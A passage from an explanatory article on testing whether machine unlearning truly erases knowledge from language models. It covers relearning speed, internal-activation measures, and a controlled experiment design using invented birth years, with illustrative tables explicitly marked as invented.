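The slower model had processed more medical text than the faster one, and its weights depend on that text, because gradient ascent on different documents would have changed them differently. Slowing relearning looks like a promising way to keep people from adding medical knowledge to a model, but relearning more slowly than the control is no better evidence about what the weights contain than relearning at the same speed.

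### Signs inside the model

Xu and colleagues look for signs in a model's internal activity that predict whether relearning will work. They compare each layer before and after unlearning with four measures:

- PCA similarity measures whether the internal states still vary mainly in the same direction.
- PCA shift measures how far the states have moved within the plane of the two directions in which they originally varied most.
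- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly the layer arranges different texts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
- Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

They summarise the shift as the mean PCA distance, averaged over the layers. For Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent, with an original accuracy of 78.9 percent on the forget set, the results were as follows:

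| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning (%) | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 2.1 | 104.6 |

The last two models look similar after unlearning if judged by accuracy alone, but their distances differ by a factor of more than ten. The distance therefore predicted which model would recover. But the model that didn't recover had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the retain set, so the distance detected a broken model.

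Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like selective and lasting loss, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and retraining raised it only to 31.5 percent. They are right to be cautious in calling this loss "seemingly irreversible", because they retrained the model on unrelated text, and in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a large drop for a method meant to preserve it.

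These measures also use the original model as their reference point. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the right reference is a model retrained without the forget set, which is the never-learned control. Distance from the original can mislead because RMU is designed to move internal states a long way, yet it leaves much of the knowledge recoverable. If the distance is small, the old knowledge is probably still there, but a large distance is hard to interpret.

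### A combined test

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an unlearning method erases birth years. The developer has to start before pretraining, because that is the only time to create a proper control. The developer invents 1,000 people with random birth years and trains two models, a taught model and a control. The training data for both contains all the names and years, but only the taught model's data pairs each name with its year. The developer then applies the unlearning method to the taught model and a copy of the control, and leaves another copy of the control unchanged.

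Each of the following tests starts from a fresh copy of the models and uses questions with four possible years:

1. For changed context, the developer rewords the questions, translates them, turns them into unfinished sentences and supplies the opening words of the answer, always without giving the year.
2. For recovery of unshown facts, the developer retrains each model on 800 of the birth years and tests it on the other 200.
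3. For relearning speed, the developer trains each model on all 1,000 and counts the steps to 90 percent accuracy, trying many learning rates and rescalings and keeping the fastest run for each model.

The numbers below are invented to show three possible outcomes:

| Test | Untouched control | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy with a changed prompt (%) | 26 | 45 | 27 | 26 |
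| Accuracy on the 200 after retraining on the 800 (%) | 28 | 75 | 30 | 28 |
| Steps to relearn all 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 180 | 99 |

Outcome A is suppression. Any one of the three results would show that the birth years survived, provided the difference from the control is larger than chance would produce. The 200 unshown facts give the clearest evidence, because the control received the same 800 answers and still had to guess these. The 75 percent savings count as memory of which year goes with which name, because the control already knew the names and years.

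In outcome B, the first two tests find nothing and relearning is slow. The model may have lost the birth years, or the unlearning method may obstruct training. If the unlearned copy of the control needs 240 steps, the method slows learning even in a model that had nothing to forget. The taught model's 180 steps then represent savings of (240 − 180) / 240 = 0.25, so it probably retains some memory that the obstruction masks. If the unlearned control also needs 180 steps, the test has detected no memory, but an attacker who can get around the obstruction might find some.

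Erasure would produce Outcome C, but a well-hidden memory could too. A model that hides each fact separately could pass the second test, and the one-weight model passes the third even though its information is intact. The difference between 99 and 100 steps should also be judged against controls trained with different random seeds, as Zhou's calibration showed.

The number of facts tested also limits the conclusion. With 200 questions and scores near 25 percent, chance alone can produce a difference of about 8.5 points between two models. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.25 + 0.75k, so it could know 11 percent of the birth years without the test detecting it. With 5,000 questions, that share falls to about 2 percent.

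Invented people are also easier to forget than real ones if they appear only a few times in the training text. The developer should repeat some of them often and in varied wordings, since Krishnan and colleagues found that common facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones. Even then, the result applies only to the method and the kinds of facts tested. Nobody can run the comparison for a real person's address that was already in the pretraining data, because no copy of the model was trained without it. The developer has to argue that the method works on the real address as it did on the invented birth years, or train a new model on data without the address.
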